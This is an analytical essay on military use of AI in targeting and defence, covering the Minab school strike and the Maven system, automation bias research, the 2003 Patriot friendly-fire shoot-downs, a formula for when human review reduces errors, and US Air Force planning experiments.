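Central Command's team for looking for civilians had also shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon had built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians in August 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. The team did not review the Minab site, which officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so nobody broke a rule by omitting this one. Practical drift was not the cause, because the cuts came from the top.

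Several groups still had to examine the target. Such reviews have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators who went through databases, images, messages and computer logs found that staff had remained highly confident in the IRGC label. The investigators also identified several points at which someone could have caught the error.

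Extra reviewers give little protection against a shared source of error, such as a wrong label that they all start from. A later reviewer may also treat each earlier approval as further evidence, although it adds no new information.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the other reported details, because images of that age would date from around 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. The images may have been older than reported, or staff may not have recognised what they showed. Newer images would solve the first problem, but the second would require someone trained to look for signs of civilian use.

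### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials describing a report that the public cannot read. They told Bloomberg they could share only a limited amount, and some may have wanted to direct blame towards political leaders or a contractor. Their account fits the satellite images and the earlier leaks. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, had already attributed the strike to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which Central Command used to create the target coordinates.

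Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, and by September officials said it had been all but complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not released its conclusions in late November, nine months after the strike, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the explosion to a US attack in testimony to the House in May, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened.

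A UN fact-finding mission on Iran published its own findings on 17 September. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". Recklessness here means going ahead despite awareness of a substantial risk, so the finding does not require that anyone knew the building was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

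According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Leaks from the Pentagon inquiry focus instead on the old label. The mission's claim matters because a commander could leave the site, which would be a reason for haste, but it needs confirmation.

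Published death tolls range from about 150 to 175, mostly because people counted at different times and in different ways. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and Iranian state media gave 168. Rescuers could not at first identify many of the bodies. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor revised the official figure to 156 after DNA tests and further investigation. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, counts only deaths it can support with independent sources. By October it had the names of at least 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The remaining differences do not affect the explanation of the strike.

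### What Maven did and did not do

The officials said that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

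Both accounts can be true. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. If so, the staff relied on a safeguard that nobody had promised. An officer who believes the software has checked the age of the data has less reason to check it themselves. No public evidence shows how many people at Central Command held this belief, or whether anyone skipped a check on the Minab site because of it.

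The case therefore supports a limited claim about AI. Maven passed on an error that some of its users expected it to catch. It also let planners assemble a long list quickly, which gave reviewers more targets to examine in the days available. But people had attached the label years earlier, chosen to open the war with a very large strike, and approved the target, so the case does not show that a machine decided to attack a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its own sources in March.

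The software may still have influenced the choice. *The New Indian Express* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign. Nobody has made public whether the software or a planner ranked the Minab site highly enough to be targeted on the first day, or what the ranking was based on. In a letter on 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth about the role of AI. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its investigation continued.

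### Whether slower review would have found the error

The obvious remedy is to give reviewers more time. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack. The shortage of time was largely induced, in the sense used earlier, because the school had stood on the site for about a decade and the United States chose when to start the war.

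But the military had ample time to correct the label between 2017 and the start of the war, and it did not. A reviewer who spent two hours rather than two minutes on the same database entry and the same old image might well have reached the same conclusion.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a useful comparison because it involved no modern AI and happened during a much slower campaign. On 7 May 1999, more than six weeks into NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to strike a nearby Yugoslav arms agency but had got its location wrong. Reviewers missed the error because the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its former address. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later told Congress that one intelligence officer had raised doubts about the location, but the strike went ahead.

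More time would have helped at Minab if someone had used it to obtain different evidence. The strongest sign that this was possible comes from CNN's sources, who said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A slower schedule might have prevented the strike if officials bypassed the warnings for lack of time, but extra days would have changed little if they did not take the warnings seriously.

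The necessary check need not have taken long. Comparing one site with a recent satellite image might take ten minutes, so 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. A civilian-harm team might have done this as part of its ordinary work, since its reviews include mapping a target's civilian surroundings and estimating who is there. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether such a review would have been enough to raise questions about Minab. Still, the reviewers would have started by asking who used the building, and the answer could have exposed the false label.

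Software could do some of this checking too. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Staff could then face a new version of Wohlstetter's problem, because most of the flags could be false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have a false label, and that the software flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the sound ones. It would produce about 59 flags, of which only nine would be real errors, and it would miss one false label. At ten minutes each, staff could investigate all the flags in about ten hours. But if they were under pressure to finish the list, they might learn that most flags are false alarms and start dismissing them.

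Automating the approval would not have helped, because a machine working from the same database would also have approved the school as a target. To avoid the mistake, the machine, like the human reviewers, would have needed access to newer images or to the analyst's 2019 note.

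## How people supervise AI recommendations

Governments usually respond to the risk of machine error by requiring a person to approve the machine's recommendations. The fifth premise of the argument for automation is that this requirement does not make the decision reliable again. At Minab, reviewers missed a wrong label partly because they started from the same records as the software. Besides better records, reviewers need to be paying attention when an error comes, know the work well enough to recognise it, and avoid overriding the machine's correct answers.

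### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate. Those parts are usually watching for the machine's failures and taking over when one happens.

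Both jobs depend on skills that fade without use. An operator who has only watched a machine for years is out of practice when it fails, which is when the plant is probably behaving strangely and needs a better operator than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the supervisors of her time were relying on skills they had gained by running the process manually, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. An analyst who spent years finding missile launchers by eye can judge a label that Maven proposes, but it is less clear how someone who has only ever approved labels would learn to judge them.

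Taking over also takes time. In manually run plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that people who supervise a machine that makes better decisions than they do have been given "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is hard to see why the same judgement should decide which results to accept.

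She wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not exist. People who argue about military AI rarely consider that option and tend to debate only whether a person or a machine should make the decision.

Medicine provides some recent evidence that people's skills fade when they work with AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 percent afterwards. The researchers compared the two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the workload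 could explain part of the fall.

### Vigilance, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Norman Mackworth studied vigilance in Britain in the 1940s, after radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals. In his experiment, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge inferred that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare fault, so an alarm has to do it, and someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

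People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a tool in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for people reviewing AI recommendations, they will miss a larger share of the errors as the AI improves and errors become rarer.

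Automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, leads to *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and *errors of commission*, in which they follow wrong advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer that prompted them to respond. It was usually right, but the researchers made it fail a few times. When it failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who had only the gauges. When it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

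The staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence risked overlooking it when Maven didn't, which is an error of omission. Accurate systems seem to increase this risk. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more such errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it beat a human forecaster. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a military example, but the ship's Aegis system had never identified the airliner,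 so the crew had no identification to reject.

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of an AI's recommendations will catch more of its mistakes but will also overturn more of its correct answers. To reduce both kinds of error, the reviewer needs more skill, or evidence that the AI did not have.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

The Patriot air defence system tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire by itself. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, and killed three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes another incident in which a Patriot wrongly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot responded by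 bombing the radar.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into a Patriot battery's shooting down of a Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003. The pilot was beginning his descent to base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft electronically, got no friendly reply, and fired.

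The crew followed their rules of engagement, and the board found causes on both sides of the encounter.

- **The software's criteria.** The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought that it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- **The identification signal.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning of it. The battery could not use a simpler code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded it.
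- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had no wider picture of who was in the air.
- **Training.** The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their exercises had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms.

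The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A person with authority to hold fire acted on a wrong label, which is a clear error of commission, but the crew had almost no way to check the label.

The F/A-18 shoot-down had a different cause. The most detailed account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and examined the shoot-downs for the Army. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to ready their launchers. He meant only to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode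 fires as soon as a launcher is ready. He either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

The safeguard added after the first accident contributed to the second. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight, since both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

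According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, whereas Patriot operates in skies full of aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in it. Hawley says he urged caution in 1992 without success. His account is personal and vindicates his own warnings, but the official inquiries support its main point about trust.

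The Pentagon's advisers reached a similar view. Defense Science Board (2005) judged the missile defence in Iraq a substantial success because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. But it found the operating procedure "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties there, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles.

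This ratio is why a very accurate classifier can still be dangerous. The two friendly aircraft lost amounted to about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties, but 18 percent of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged. The sortie count is only a rough denominator, since some flights passed no Patriot and others passed several. Still, a crew whose system had been right about nearly every aircraft would have had good reason to trust it in general but much less reason to trust a missile warning.

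The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, an earlier Army study had recommended the same and questioned how much expertise the Army expected of its crews. The general in charge of air defence training had described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as one of vigilance, asking how to prepare people for almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

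### When review reduces errors

More human involvement can also make results worse. Let *e* be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of the machine's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a machine errs in 5 percent of cases, and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of its errors but overturns 5 percent of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 50 errors and the reviewer corrects 30 of them. The reviewer also overturns about 48 of the 950 correct answers. The final error rate is 6.75 percent, higher than the machine's 5 percent alone. If the reviewer overturns only 1 percent of the correct answers, the final rate falls to 2.95 percent.

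Review lowers the error rate only if

*c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If a machine errs in 5 percent of cases, a reviewer reduces the final error rate only by being more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine errs in 1 percent of cases, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. The table shows how the final error rate changes as the machine improves and the reviewer stays the same, catching 60 percent of the machine's errors.

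| Machine alone | Reviewer overturns 1% of correct answers | Reviewer overturns 5% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 2.95% | 6.75% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 5.35% |

The more careful reviewer greatly improves decisions when the machine is poor but makes them slightly worse when it is very good. This is a numerical example of Bainbridge's problem, and it understates the difficulty because reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

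The formula assumes only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one always gives the right one. It also counts all errors as equally bad, which is seldom true in war. If the 1,000 cases are proposed strikes, the less careful reviewer prevents 30 strikes on wrong targets but also blocks about 48 valid ones. That is worthwhile if striking a wrong target is more than 1.6 times as bad as missing or delaying a strike on a valid one, and striking a school is far worse than that. The same reviewer would do more harm than good where holding fire is the worse mistake, such as when most of the objects on a radar really are incoming missiles.

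In Patriot's eleven engagements in Iraq, that reviewer would on average have saved 1.2 of the two aircraft and let through 0.45 of the nine missiles. Eleven engagements are too few to prove anything, but this result may help explain why the inquiries wanted more human control there. To catch 60 percent of such errors, though, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed a link to headquarters or the missing code.

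In some tasks, people should not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle that clears the deck safely, and manual correction makes a crash more likely, so the Navy instructs pilots in its manual to stay out of the loop and monitor the launch closely. But a catapult launch is nearly the same every time, and nobody is trying to deceive the computer.

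### The aircraft identification experiments

To use the formula, a military would need to know how often its own people catch errors and how often they introduce them. Few researchers have measured this. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest relevant experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023).

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice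 was right.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser was described as well tested. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it and experience using it. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence caused by a little knowledge.

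The interpretation is plausible, but the main measure was whether people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. People with the most background may have switched less because they were better at judging the advice or because they were more stubborn. The factors in the main analysis also explained only about 2 percent of the variation in switching, so a commander could not use them to identify who is likely to over-rely on AI.

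In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison included only AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
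| Trials with AI advice, easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, understate the risk that people will go along with a machine's mistake, because they include trials in which the advice was right.

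The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI's advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 analyzed. About half of the advice was right. If the 229 trials classed as aversion were all real rejections, the cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, and so did the public. More likely, many participants already had the right answer and no reason to change it. The results therefore don't establish that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that cadets and the public were equally averse.

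Bias may not fully explain why the public followed wrong advice more readily than the cadets did. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. However, the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

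Another result supports the view that the cadets used advice more sensibly. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public's rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while among the public, agreement was more common.

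Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering, and they knew more about AI. They took the test three years after the public did, and chatbots had become widespread in between. They were volunteers from one course who earned a little extra credit, and none had yet served as an officer. They compared shapes in a quiet room, with one aircraft at a time and no queue. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, since participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice. The results are encouraging about one kind of mistake, but they do not show how a tired targeting cell would treat a recommendation after reviewing hundreds of others.

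### What officers say they trust

For *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), Paul Lushenko, an Army officer and scholar, surveyed a more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. He used a *conjoint experiment*: he described hypothetical AI tools for strategic decisions in a crisis, varied several of their features at random, and measured how each feature affected the officers' answers. Their trust depended on a combination of a tool's technical features, how the military would use it, and who would oversee it.

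These officers trusted AI in some circumstances and not others, which fits the cadets' attention to how well an adviser had been tested. But Lushenko surveyed officers about hypothetical systems. An officer who sincerely insists on strict oversight can still approve a recommendation without checking it when thirty more are waiting. The survey shows what officers would want to know before relying on a system, but they may not have that information in an actual headquarters.

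### A simulated nuclear warning

The only experiment here on nuclear warning is an undergraduate thesis by Tao, who summarised it online. *AI-nuclear integration* put 113 people in a position like Petrov's during the false missile warning of 1983. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first, all within one minute and 45 seconds. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

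Two groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. The AI was reliable in the first four crises for one group, but for the other it rated a quiet situation as very dangerous in one of those crises. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a first strike.

Among people who had seen only a reliable AI, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of people without AI and 9.1 percent of people who had seen the AI fail. Tao concludes that a run of good advice created automation bias and that one visible failure removed it.

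These percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably. No academic journal had reviewed the thesis when Tao posted the summary, and 68 percent of the participants reported no relevant expertise. The study also had no group with a human adviser. People might have followed a human analyst with the same record just as readily, in which case the effect has little to do with machines. Deferring to an adviser after four correct calls may not count as a bias, although this adviser had no information that the participants lacked.

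The most interesting finding is the effect of the visible failure, which suggests an easy way to train people. But the AI was wrong in the test that mattered, so distrusting it could only help. Dietvorst's results suggest that the same people might also reject a correct warning. Bainbridge had considered making a system fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because the operators would stop trusting the system.

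### When people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, analysed 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as a reviewer of targets does. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of a gain.

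The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another on identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. In terms of the formula, the bird experts had a high *c* and a low *w*.

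This partly supports the fifth premise. Adding a person to a machine that was already better at the task usually made the result worse. But the premise is too general, because reviewers who had information the machine lacked improved on its results. The experiments in the review also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's language models, and few involved people who had used the same system for a long time.

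In a study published in October 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors gained little from access to GPT-4, apparently because they did not use it well.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, with more than 100,000 women, had a much better result. AI software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan, with suspicious areas marked. In 2025 Kristina Lång's team reported that this arrangement found 29 percent more cancers than the usual two readers per scan, with 44 percent less reading and no significant rise in false alarms. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it does not show that the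 radiologists improved on what the AI would have achieved by itself.

The Swedish radiologists gave more attention to the scans that the software rated most likely to show cancer. A targeting staff could similarly send any proposed target with old imagery or nearby civilians to a second reviewer. Choosing the right cases would be harder for a military, however, because it often never finds out who was in the building it struck. Hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer and can use those results to correct the software's scores.

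## The case for giving decisions to machines

Evidence that people supervise machines badly does not show which decisions machines should make instead. Advocates of automation have at least three different proposals.

In *decision support*, machines do more of the preparation and people make the choice. *Bounded delegation* lets a machine act by itself on a narrow task, within limits that people set in advance. *Strategic delegation* would let a machine choose whether to start, escalate or respond to a war. People who confuse the three can treat a successful test of planning software as a reason to automate a missile launch.

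### Who argues for what

Decision support has many advocates and few outright opponents. The War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffs proposes that software take over most information production, while experienced officers stay to question the information and answer for it. Commanders would still decide how much risk to accept. Critics mostly object to how militaries use such tools. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would stop AI targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire (Gallego 2026).

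Bounded delegation is more contested. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief supports it where an attacker moves faster than any human reviewer, but rejects both full autonomy and full human control as general policies. Hegseth also cited speed when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. However, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds.

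American policy is unsettled. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A week later, Gallego wrote to warn against weakening the directive's safeguards in a hurry. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law requiring that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress for Hegseth's new command looked doubtful by December.

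Few people openly advocate strategic delegation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in 2019, when they proposed an automated system for nuclear retaliation. Hill and Gerras predict that weapons in combat will decide without human intervention, but they do not propose letting machines decide whether to go to war. Many supporters of the two milder proposals oppose strategic delegation.

### The DASH experiments

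The strongest evidence for decision support comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of three experiments that the US Air Force ran in 2025. Each tested software against military staff at drawing up courses of action, which are plans for carrying out a mission with the forces available. After the first experiment, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster without causing more mistakes.

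In the second experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all the machine plans would have worked, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude said they occurred because developers had just two weeks to build the tools, and that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

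The official account of the same experiment is more favourable. Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as humans. It adds that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also contained many errors.

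Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be flawed. A planner who spent two minutes on each of the 300 would need ten hours, so people would have to rely on software to choose which plans they saw, and that choice could matter as much as the quality of the plans.

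The third experiment was the Nellis trial of September 2025, described earlier. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven development teams, six from companies and one from the Air Force.

The best of several tools produced 97 percent viable plans in under a minute, while typical human performance was 48 percent in about 19 minutes. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average of each. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans, so readers cannot tell how much of the 97 percent was due to luck. Plans also counted as viable if they could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, even if they were not the wisest options or an enemy could easily counter them.

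Col. John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense about other limits (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). He had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew Air Force operations in the air, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. At least one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

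People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of weapons data. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. That advantage would matter in war, which also produces unfamiliar problems and too much information. But someone would have to prepare the data, as the vendor did here, and in war they would probably be working from incomplete or contradictory reports.

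The organisers also simulated weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This limited the test in the area where Claude had reported an error in the previous experiment. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's planning model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

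Even with these limits, the time saved is probably large. If a machine made a draft in one minute and an experienced planner needed five more to finish it, the total of six minutes would still be less than a third of 19 minutes. The experiments make a good case for having machines write drafts and people finish them, as long as the data are in order.

Later trials have added little evidence about the quality of decisions. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a follow-up in May 2026 showed much faster decisions, though his team was still analysing the data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a more recent trial in which a Space Force member led a joint crew and researchers measured workload.

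None of the experiments tested what happens when a thinking enemy tries to corrupt the data. The War on the Rocks article warns that an adversary could feed a headquarters decoy formations and false signals without tampering with its software. A small staff that had stopped planning by hand might process this false information efficiently, or be unable to plan when the network failed. The article proposes trying new staff designs at one headquarters first, which would test these risks better than another two-week event.

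### Automatic defence of ships and bases

Bounded delegation is much older than AI planning tools. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for approaching objects, uses their speed and path to identify threats to the ship, fires at those threats, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The US Army later used a land version to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Aegis ships can also fire longer-range missiles at targets automatically, using rules that the crew stores in the system.

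People decide beforehand when to turn on the automatic mode, which directions the weapon may fire in, and what speeds and courses count as threatening. The machine then determines only whether each object is moving as an attacking missile would, not whether the country is at war or what an enemy government intends.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that the White House wants updated, treats such defences as a special case. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive waives this review for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that leave little time to respond or involve many weapons at once. The waiver covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people.

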